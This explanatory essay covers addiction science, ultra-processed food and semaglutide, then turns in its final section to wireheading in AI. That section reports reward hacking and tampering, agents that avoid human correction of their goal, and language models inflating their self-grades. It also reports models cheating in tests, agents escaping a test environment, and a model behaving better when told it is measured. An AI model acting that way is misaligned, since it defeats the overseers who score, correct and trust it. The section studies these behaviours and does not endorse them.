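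In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), the philosopher Hanna Pickard asks why people would keep choosing something so harmful. She argues that drugs relieve distress, and that many people with long addictions have psychiatric problems and little else that would help. *Demand for heroin in rats*, by Kearns, Bird and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment that fits this argument. Rats had to work increasingly hard for heroin on one lever, and some could press another lever for a break from a task they had to keep doing to avoid shocks. As heroin took more work, these rats took more breaks. They also valued heroin less than rats whose second lever did nothing, because relief from a threat had partly replaced the drug.

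Neil Levy, another philosopher, accepts that addiction involves abnormal changes in the brain but denies that this makes it a brain disease. He argues in *Addiction Is Not a Brain Disease (and It Matters)* (2013) that these changes need not impair a person in every environment, and that whether they do depends partly on how available drugs are and what alternatives the person has.

Markus Heilig and colleagues answered critics like these in *Addiction as a Brain Disease Revised* (2021). They point out that people recover from many diseases without treatment, so recovering without it doesn't mean addiction isn't a disease. Survey definitions of addiction also include many mild cases, which are the most likely to improve. The disease view doesn't require people to lose all control, because a brain disorder can distort how someone weighs a drug against other things and still leave them able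 to choose. They add that genes account for roughly half of the differences in people's risk of addiction.

Recovery rates look different in a clinic and in a survey, which contributes to the dispute. Suppose 100 people become dependent every year, of whom 90 recover after two years and 10 stay dependent for twenty. At any moment there are 180 people with short addictions (90 × 2) and 200 with long ones (10 × 20). A doctor would correctly find that most current patients have a lasting illness, while a survey would correctly show that 90% of people who become dependent recover quickly.

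Heyman's side can reply that Heilig and colleagues define "disease" so broadly that it no longer separates addiction from other bad habits. Learning any habit changes the brain, and genes influence many traits that nobody calls diseases. The other side can answer that incentives also persuade people with diabetes to take their medicine, so responding to payment doesn't show that someone is healthy. Together with the veterans' recovery, the voucher results are good evidence against the idea that a drug makes its users unable to respond to anything else, though vouchers can't settle whether addiction is a disease. But a quarter of the people who received vouchers in Higgins's trial left treatment early, so people who can respond to an incentive may still find it hard to stop.

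### What makes a drug harder to resist

Larger doses usually make a drug harder to turn down. Monkeys choose cocaine over food more often as the dose rises, but the dose hardly affects rats' choices between cocaine and saccharin. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations using an asymmetric cocaine versus*, a 2025 study, concludes that most rats strongly prefer nondrug rewards, but that researchers can overcome this preference by changing the effort each reward requires, the dose or the timing.

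The speed of a drug's delivery can matter even when the dose is the same. In *The Speed of Cocaine Delivery Determines the Subsequent Motivation to Self-Administer the Drug* (2013), rats received each dose over either 5 or 90 seconds, and those used to the fast injections later worked harder for cocaine. Fast delivery seems to strengthen the desire for the drug more than the appeal of its cues, which hardly depended on speed in the experiment by Samaha and colleagues.

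An alternative to the drug protects an animal only if it is easy to reach. Venniro's rats took more of the drug when the door to their companion opened after a delay, or when choosing the companion meant getting a shock. People often face the same problem, because finding a job or repairing a friendship can take months, while a drug acts within seconds or minutes.

Rats that act impulsively or seek out unfamiliar places are more likely to become compulsive cocaine users, according to Oxford University Press's review. Genes can't explain all of the variation between individuals. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that the mice in Pascoli's 2018 experiment differed even though they were genetically identical. They had also stimulated themselves about equally often before the shocks began. The researchers suspect that small differences in the animals' earlier lives had altered how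 their genes worked, but they had not yet tested this.

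## Does engineered food defeat the regulation of appetite?

A person can live without nicotine or cocaine but not without food. The body regulates food intake through several mechanisms, some acting within a meal and others over months.

### How the body limits eating

As the stomach fills, nerve endings in its wall detect the stretching and signal the brain. Once nutrients reach the intestine, cells there release hormones that reduce appetite, such as cholecystokinin and glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1). Together these signals help end a meal.

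The slower control depends partly on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in rough proportion to the fat they hold. When someone loses fat, leptin falls and hunger grows. The few children born unable to make leptin eat huge amounts and become severely obese, but leptin injections reduce their appetite. Most people with obesity already have high leptin levels, though, and injections do little for them. Leptin therefore seems to protect people better against starving than against overeating.

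In 2016 David Polidori, Kevin Hall and colleagues estimated how strongly the body defends its weight. They studied people with diabetes taking a drug that removes sugar through the urine, so they lost energy without noticing. For every kilogram lost, appetite rose by about 100 kilocalories (kcal) a day and the body burned about 25 kcal a day less. If the body resisted weight gain equally strongly, food that raised someone's appetite by 500 kcal a day would stop adding weight after 4 kg, because 4 × (100 + 25) = 500. Many people gain far more than that, so the body probably resists weight gain less strongly than weight loss.

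The signals that end a meal are limited in a different way, because many of them arrive late. The stomach passes only a few kcal a minute to the intestine, while people can easily swallow 30 kcal in that time. Meanwhile, the brain estimates the food's energy from its taste, smell and texture, and from what followed earlier meals. Digestion can later correct that estimate. For example, rats that drink flavoured water while a tube delivers sugar into their stomachs learn to prefer that flavour. But the correction mostly affects later meals, so a person can overeat before it comes.

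### Sweetness, richness and speed

Artificial sweeteners separate taste from energy, as saccharin did for the hungry mice. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, 641 children drank one small can a day of either an artificially sweetened drink or a sugary one with about 104 kcal more, without knowing which they had. After 18 months, the children given the sugary drink had gained 1 kg more on average than the others. The extra sugar came to about 57,000 kcal, the energy in more than 7 kg of body fat, so their bodies compensated for most of it but not all. The artificial sweetener did some good here because it replaced sugar that the children's bodies would not have fully compensated for.

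Few natural foods apart from milk are rich in both fat and sugar. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, Dana Small and colleagues found that volunteers bid more for snacks that combined fat with carbohydrate than for equally liked snacks that had the same calories but only one of the two. This is some of the best evidence that a manufactured combination can be supernormal for people, though the study measured what people would pay, not how much they ate.

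Energy density, the number of kcal in each gram, matters because the stomach responds to volume. Half a kilogram of food provides 500 kcal at 1 kcal per gram and 1,000 kcal at 2 kcal per gram, but stretches the stomach about the same amount in both cases. People partly compensate for this difference. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* analysed meals from a feeding trial and found that people were sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

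Soft food has a similar effect, since it needs little chewing and people can swallow more of it before the later signals arrive.

### What happened when researchers supplied the food

Nutrition researchers often describe industrial products made from extracted ingredients and additives as ultra-processed. The category includes most breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Both diets offered participants about twice the energy they needed, with similar amounts of fat, carbohydrate and fibre. Participants could eat as much or as little as they liked.

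Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. One day a week they ate a separate menu inside a sealed room that measured their energy use, and on those days their intake was almost the same on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 kcal), so ultra-processing doesn't make people overeat on every menu.

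The extra eating also shrank over time. Intake fell by about 25 kcal each day on the ultra-processed diet, compared with 8 on the other diet. If intake had kept falling at those rates, the gap would have closed about four weeks after the middle of the two-week diet period, but that period was too short to tell whether this would have happened.

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, called UPDATE. The researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 London hospital workers with overweight or obesity, who ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed British nutritional advice. The participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

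Participants already got about two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, and the trial gave them healthier versions, which helps explain why they lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet. After eight weeks, the minimally processed diet had still produced more weight loss and reduced cravings more. However, participants rated its flavours lower, and ten people dropped out while eating it, compared with none during the other diet. Some of the extra weight loss may have occurred because people enjoyed the food less.

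*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested whether an ultra-processed diet changes how much people aged 18 to 25 eat afterwards. For two weeks, participants in the trial ate a diet that was either 81% ultra-processed or free of ultra-processed food, with enough calories to keep their weight steady. They then helped themselves at a buffet. Overall, the diet made no difference to how much they ate there. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but they were only one subgroup of a small trial, so the result needs to be replicated.

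Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, argue that the trials don't show that processing causes obesity. They think the extra eating in the ward studies is probably temporary, and point out that no trial outside a ward has found weight gain on the ultra-processed diet. They add that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet hardly changed.

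A steady share doesn't rule out an effect, since the foods may have become richer or easier to overeat. The review's criticism of the category is more convincing. It describes a comparison of four systems for classifying processed food. When researchers divided people into fifths by how much of it they ate, any two systems put fewer than half of the people in the same fifth. If experts can't agree on which foods belong in the category, it makes more sense to ask which properties of a food lead people to eat more.

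### Which properties account for the extra eating

Participants in the 2019 trial did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain why they ate more. They also ate these meals faster, by 17 kcal a minute. If the signals that end a meal lag ten minutes behind the food, this would add 170 kcal to each meal, or 510 a day over three meals. The ten-minute figure was chosen to match the trial's result, but the calculation shows that a modest delay could be enough. People whose eating speed differed more between the diets also tended to show a larger difference in intake, though speed accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (r = 0.45, r² = 0.20).

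Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, directly tested the effect of eating speed. They gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each, both about 95% ultra-processed and matched for energy density, portion size and how much people liked them. One diet consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly, and the other of foods that people eat quickly. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the difference did not shrink over the two weeks.

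This is strong evidence that texture matters even when all the food is ultra-processed. The slow diet also had more protein (21% of energy, compared with 16%) and less fat, but Forde and colleagues found no sign that these differences explained the result.

People may eat more on a lower-protein diet because they keep eating until they have had enough protein. In the 2019 trial, participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. Protein supplied 15.6% of the energy in the unprocessed diet and 14% in the ultra-processed one. To get the same protein from the ultra-processed diet, a person has to eat 15.6 ÷ 14 = 1.11 times as many calories. For someone eating about 2,500 kcal on the unprocessed diet, that is an extra 280 kcal, roughly half the observed difference. Hall and colleagues also estimate that protein could explain at most half the difference, and note that people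 could have chosen the foods with more protein instead.

Energy density is another likely cause. The two diets had equal energy density overall, but only because the ultra-processed meals included drinks with added fibre, and drinks do little to fill people up. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had 85% more energy per gram than the food in the other diet. In an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group, Hall named energy density as one likely driver. Another was the number of hyperpalatable foods, such as those high in both fat and sugar or both fat and salt.

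Hall designed a second ward trial to separate them. Slides published by the nutrition blog Food Politics (2024) describe four week-long diets that varied the two properties. Early results he presented that year suggested that people overate far less when ultra-processed meals were low in both. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* focuses on the unprocessed diet in the 2019 data and argues that people have a "nutritional intelligence" that helps them choose well among unprocessed foods.

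These causes overlap, because people tend to eat soft, dry, energy-rich food quickly. Eating speed has the best experimental support, and it works by delaying the body's signals. The signals still arrive, which may be why the extra eating is limited.

### Is such food addictive?

The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and her colleagues developed the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the official symptoms of drug addiction to food, including craving, failed attempts to cut down and eating despite harm. In 2023 they reported that about 14% of adults and 12% of children meet its threshold. People rarely report losing control over beans; the foods they name most often are rich in fat and refined carbohydrate, such as chocolate, ice cream and pizza.

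In 2022 Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio argued that highly processed foods meet the standards for addiction that the US Surgeon General applied to tobacco in 1988, because people use them compulsively and the foods change mood and reinforce eating. They added that the foods cause strong cravings. Animal experiments offer some support. In 2010 Paul Johnson and Paul Kenny reported that rats with almost unlimited access to bacon, cheesecake and similar food kept eating it when a light warned of an electric shock, as some rats do with cocaine.

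Critics reply that a questionnaire built from the symptoms of addiction can't show that food causes them. Many people who score highly also have binge eating disorder, and the questionnaire may be measuring that disorder. Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed in 2014 that "eating addiction" would be a better name than "food addiction", since nobody had identified an addictive ingredient. Gearhardt's side can answer that cigarettes are more addictive than nicotine patches, so how a product delivers its ingredients may matter as much as what they are.

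If very palatable food hijacks the brain as drugs do, it should cause a comparable surge of dopamine. Darcey, Guo and colleagues looked for such a surge in 50 young adults in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024, final version 2025). They used a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, it pushes some of the tracer off, and the scan signal falls. Researchers have used the same method to measure responses to drugs. After participants drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar, the average signal did not change significantly. Individual responses varied widely and were not clearly related to body fat.

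A smaller pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), had found that a milkshake did release dopamine, both in healthy-weight people and in patients with severe obesity. The larger study deserves more weight, but it shows only that any release was probably too small or too brief for the scan to detect. It is still good evidence against the popular claim that such food affects dopamine as strongly as cocaine does.

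A small dopamine surge doesn't settle whether food can be addictive, since the rats that preferred saccharin to cocaine were also choosing the smaller surge. Nicotine, too, produces weak and inconsistent signals in these scans. Gearhardt's case has stronger support from behaviour, since a minority of people eat particular foods in ways that resemble addiction. It isn't yet known whether the foods cause this behaviour or only appeal to people already prone to it.

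### What manufacturers intended

Manufacturers use research to adjust foods so that people like them more. In *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013), the journalist Michael Moss describes how the market researcher Howard Moskowitz developed a new flavour of Dr Pepper. Moskowitz prepared 61 versions and ran nearly 4,000 tastings to find the "bliss point", the level of sweetness that people like most. His data also showed how much flavouring the company could leave out before people noticed, which helped it cut costs.

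Tobacco companies owned several of the largest American food manufacturers from the 1980s, and lawsuits later forced them to release internal documents. In 2019 Kim Nguyen, Laura Schmidt and colleagues used these documents to show that the companies had sold sweet drinks to children with colours, flavours and marketing methods they had developed for cigarettes. In 2023 Tera Fazzino and colleagues found that, among foods sold between 1988 and 2001, those from tobacco-owned brands were 80% more likely than others to combine carbohydrate and salt at levels the researchers class as hyperpalatable. The documents are direct evidence about marketing, but the comparison of foods doesn't show why the companies chose those recipes.

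The stronger charge is that companies set out to make food addictive or to defeat the feeling of fullness. The food scientist Steven Witherly told Moss that puffed snacks which melt in the mouth fool the brain into registering no calories, an effect he called "vanishing caloric density". He was explaining why the snacks sell, which doesn't establish what their makers intended. In December 2025 San Francisco's city attorney sued ten food companies, alleging that they had designed their products to be addictive. An earlier lawsuit, by a young man who blamed such foods for his diabetes and liver disease, had failed in August because he had not tied his illness to specific products.

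A company can produce food that weakens satiety without understanding how satiety works. If it tests many recipes and keeps the ones that sell best, it will tend to keep those that people go on eating, whatever the reason.

### An artificial signal of fullness

The intestine releases GLP-1 after a meal, but enzymes break most of it down within minutes. The drug semaglutide activates the same receptors for days. In a 2021 trial led by Martin Friedrichsen, 72 adults with obesity took semaglutide or a placebo for 20 weeks and then ate as much lunch as they wanted. The semaglutide group ate 35% less. In a much larger trial published that year, people taking the drug lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 2%.

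The average loss was about 15 kg. By the 2016 estimate of 125 kcal a day per kilogram lost, the body would resist that loss with 1,875 kcal a day of extra appetite and saved energy, nearly as much as many people eat. Semaglutide is unlikely to suppress that much appetite on its own, so it probably also weakens the body's response to losing weight. Hall reached the same conclusion from a mathematical model in 2024.

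Semaglutide also hijacks appetite, but in the opposite direction from saccharin. It mimics a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, even when the person hasn't eaten, and so people eat less. Like engineered food, the drug exploits the brain's reliance on a proxy, but most people who take it want this effect.

The drug imitates a fullness signal, and people with obesity eat much less when they take it. This suggests that they still have at least part of the ability to respond to fullness, and that a stronger signal can engage it. If they had lost that ability, the drug should do little, as extra leptin does. Its success doesn't mean they were short of GLP-1 to begin with, just as a painkiller relieving a headache doesn't mean that a shortage of painkillers caused it.

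Some patients taking these drugs for diabetes or obesity noticed that they also wanted less alcohol. An early trial of a related drug, exenatide, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking. Three trials of semaglutide have since had more positive results.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested low doses of semaglutide in 48 people who were not seeking treatment. Before and after the treatment period, participants were given their favourite drink in a laboratory. They could earn money by delaying drinking for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those on semaglutide drank less, although only 25 people provided complete data for this test.

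Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, treated 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. All were offered therapy sessions. Over 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with the placebo. After adjustment for earlier drinking, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four heavy drinking days a month.

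In the third trial, Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave semaglutide tablets or a placebo to 50 people for eight weeks. According to Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), the drug reduced craving in daily life but did not significantly reduce the craving people reported after holding and smelling their favourite drink for three minutes.

| Compared with placebo | Injections, 9 weeks | Injections, 26 weeks | Tablets, 8 weeks |
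|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking days | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Drinks on each drinking day | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Craving in daily life | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Total alcohol | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |

The drug seems to help people stop after a few drinks more than it helps them abstain. Self-reports may exaggerate the improvement. In the 26-week trial, the placebo group reported drinking about a kilogram less pure alcohol a month, but their levels of a blood marker of drinking did not change. The marker did fall in the semaglutide group, so the difference between the groups is probably real. Many participants could also have guessed which treatment they were getting, since 57% of those on semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7% of those on placebo.

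Alcohol contains energy, so semaglutide might just make people too full to drink. Participants in the 26-week trial had been drinking about 73 grams of alcohol a day, or roughly 500 kcal. Those who lost more weight on semaglutide also cut their heavy drinking more, but Klausen and colleagues did not measure how much people ate and couldn't separate the two effects. In the trial of tablets, drinking fell without any weight loss, according to epocrates, which suggests that people don't need to lose weight to drink less on the drug.

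Drugs without calories offer a better test. Among 13 smokers in the nine-week trial, those on semaglutide cut down on cigarettes more than those on the placebo. Among 31 smokers in the 26-week trial, the drug made no clear difference. Cannabis use fell in the trial of tablets, but only 11 participants used it. So the evidence that a satiety signal restrains drives other than hunger is promising for alcohol but weak for everything else.

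The restraint also depends on continued treatment, at least for eating. A year after the large weight-loss trial ended, people who had stopped semaglutide had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, note that no trial has shown whether people keep drinking less after they stop the drug.

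## Is wireheading in artificial agents the same failure as addiction?

Semaglutide works because the brain responds to a fullness hormone whether or not a meal caused it. A reinforcement learner can take the same kind of shortcut, because anything that raises its reward counts as success, even if it hasn't done its task.

### Hacking a reward and tampering with it

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which rises when a program does what its designer wants, from the observed reward, the number the program receives. A program can raise the observed reward in several ways without raising the intended reward.

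Reward hacking exploits a badly chosen reward and leaves the reward process intact. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designer wants it to explore, but it can earn just as much by driving in circles, even though its sensors and reward calculation work correctly.

Reward function tampering changes how an agent's reward is calculated. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a program that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants the program to gain 1 point for each diamond it delivers to a goal area and lose 1 for each rock, but the grid also contains two switches that reverse these values, one for diamonds and one for rocks. With one diamond and two rocks, delivering only the diamond earns 1 point. Flipping the rock switch and delivering everything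 earns 3, so a program that maximises its reward will flip the switch and deliver the rocks too.

In input tampering, the program leaves the reward calculation unchanged but gives it false information. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the program's camera shows in the goal area, and the program can add fake diamonds to the picture. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The car uses the bug to make the receiver report that the car has arrived, and then stops driving.

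Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended. In the mathematics of the grid, a switch is a square like any other, and flipping it is a violation only because the designer assumed the program would leave it alone. Biological drives have no designer, so the standard for them is the benefit that a cue indicated while the drive was evolving.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagined an extreme form of input tampering, a delusion box that lets an agent replace anything its sensors report. They asked which idealised agents, with unlimited computing power, would use it.

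Their reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the box can fix that reward at 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it can earn without the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

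P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that does well at its task will switch later, but it will still switch. One that earns 0.5 by doing the task as intended will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure.

Two other agents also use the box. One tries to reach a goal that it recognises from its observations, so it programs the box to show that goal. The other tries to predict its next observation, so it programs the box to show something monotonous. Only an agent built to gain knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

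Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to alter or delete the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box has no more reward to gain, but it can still lose the ability to keep collecting it. In the case they analysed, its best behaviour was the same as that of an agent built only to survive. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, by contrast, starved beside a food lever. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* expresses doubt that such an agent could protect itself, since today's reinforcement learners don't model themselves. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent does. The disagreement matters for safety because a wireheaded machine might stop doing anything, or it might act to keep people from interfering, as AISafety.info points out.

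### Agents that value the world they model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a different kind of agent, which builds a model of the world from its observations and assigns value to the state of the world in that model, not to the observations. Suppose such an agent has delivered one real diamond and could tape photographs of three more to its camera lens. The number of diamonds in view would rise to four, but the number in its model would stay at one because the model includes the fact that the other three are photographs.

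Similar reasoning protects the reward function if the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, flipping the rock switch and delivering everything scores 3 by the altered function, but 1 − 2 = −1 by the current one. Delivering only the diamond scores 1 by the current function, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes on animal and machine minds, describes the difference as whether the agent evaluates an action before or after taking it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which set out Hibbard's proposal, shows that under some usual assumptions such agents will not choose to change what they value.

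This protection works only if the agent has an accurate model, as Hibbard (2013) notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the model correctly, or the agent can raise its reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

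An agent that protects its current goal will do so even if that goal is mistaken. In another version of the grid, the agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and a human can correct the error. An agent that plans to preserve its current reward function walks around the human and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that plans as though its goal will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the correction or seek it. That agent passes the human on its way, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

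### A drug in the game of Snake

Programs can be drawn away from their intended task without reasoning about their own goals. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to reproduce addiction in Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. The snake grows with each seed, and the game ends when it hits a wall or itself. Their program used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation.

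An ordinary seed gave 20 points and added one cell to the snake. The grid also contained a "drug" that gave more points but used up more space. The weaker drug gave 30 points and added four cells, and the stronger gave 120 points and added eight. The snake started with 60 free cells. Filling them with ordinary seeds would earn 1,200 points, while the weaker drug could earn at most 450 and the stronger 900, so eating either drug reduced the total score the snake could reach.

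Programs that trained with either drug scored lower than programs for which the drug gave no points. But they ate only slightly more drug than seeds, and the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the programs had learned a mediocre compromise, which more exploration during training might have fixed.

The study also derives a condition under which addiction should appear whatever the snake's situation. If the drug is worth k times as much as a seed, the condition for this grid is

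(k − 1) / 0.9 > 60

so the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. Behzadan and colleagues describe the stronger drug as meeting the condition, but it was worth only six. They also set out to extend Redish's model, in which a drug produces a surge that learning can't cancel. In the game, the drug only gave extra points, which a learner can come to expect like any others. The programs never touched their reward process, so the result is better evidence of short-sighted learning than of either addiction or wireheading.

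### Language models that grade themselves

Some programs learn to tamper when they have the means. In Metoyer's tests, a maze program solved 71 of 80 mazes when it had no tampering action and 2 of 80 when it had one. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models, which increasingly help to evaluate their own work during training.

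Researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answers, but the grades did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward, so a model that always gave itself 1 would earn more than one that made mistakes and graded them honestly.

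When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 over 500 rounds of training, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, both were about 0.20. The self-graded model had learned to give itself high grades instead of writing good summaries.

Part of this inflation was overconfidence unrelated to reward. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so only the difference, about 0.37, is evidence of wireheading. The effect was much smaller on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and a shortcut together.

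The experiment used small models and a very simple shortcut. It is useful mainly because it isolates the cause, since the models did the same grading in both conditions and only the link between grades and reward changed. The models didn't need to understand that link, because high grades brought high reward and so training made high grades more likely.

### What frontier models did in 2026

Larger models can reason about what will earn them reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's beliefs about what earns reward control its behaviour. This is difficult because a model seeking a high score from its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves exactly like one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

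The researchers therefore separated the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, all before any safety training, and trained copies on invented documents. Some documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and others implied that it rewarded honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

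| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so in this test the model became much more responsive to the grader's apparent preferences. The trend also appeared on coding tasks, though its strength varied. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

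This is reward-seeking, which falls short of reward tampering because the models changed their answers to suit the grader but did not alter the grader itself. The method also cannot be used to determine whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Models can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that it will score well by obeying them.

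Other tests measure how often models actually cheat. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes that incident and an August study by Anthropic, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

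The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test counts tampering with the scorer together with ordinary reward hacking, so these figures don't show how often either model tampered.

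A low rate of cheating in tests may also overstate a model's honesty elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) chose an environment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated, and added a line saying that it measured the behaviour of AI agents. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the newer model behaves differently when told that its behaviour is being measured.

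### Where the comparison with addiction holds

Everitt and colleagues list electrodes and pleasurable drugs as examples of reward function tampering, and virtual reality as an example of input tampering. The cases from biology fall into much the same categories, but many animals respond to a false cue that they did nothing to create, whereas in a machine the agent itself does the tampering.

| Case | What is false | Source of the false signal | Closest machine failure |
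|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel beetle and beer bottle | The stimulus | An accident | Misleading input |
| Reed warbler and cuckoo chick | The stimulus | A parasite that benefits | Input manipulation by an outsider |
| Person with a diet drink | The stimulus | The person, on purpose | Input tampering |
| Rat with an electrode | The internal signal | The rat, using an experimenter's equipment | Reward function tampering |
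| Person taking cocaine | The internal signal and what the brain learns from it | The person, often with a seller who benefits | Reward function tampering, with faulty learning |

The cuckoo benefits from the warbler's mistake and tobacco companies benefit from smokers', but nobody benefits when an agent enters a delusion box. An agent whose reward depends on people, however, can exploit them as the cuckoo exploits the warbler. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis that social media programs influence users' emotions to obtain more "likes". If so, the programs are tampering with their reward by manipulating the people who supply it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) addresses the related problem of a machine corrupting the people it learns its values from, and proposes judging each outcome by the values people hold at a different time. Outsiders could benefit too. *Alignment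 Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can reinforce brand promotion or political propaganda, even though the model isn't trying to raise its reward.

Wireheading differs most from cocaine addiction in what the learner comes to believe. Suppose an agent uses the box to fix its reward at 1 per step and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. The total discounted reward is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Once the agent has learned this value, its estimate stops rising because it is correct. In Redish's account, a drug keeps pushing its learned value above the reward it gives, and in Robinson and Berridge's, people can come to want a drug more without enjoying it more. An addicted person may therefore pursue something that disappoints them by their own standards, whereas the agent gets exactly what it maximises and disappoints only its designer.

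Ring and Orseau compare their agents with human drug users and find the reinforcement learner a poor match, because it keeps its ability to reason and learn about the world. They think the agents that pursue goals or predictions are a closer match, because using the box requires them to blind themselves.

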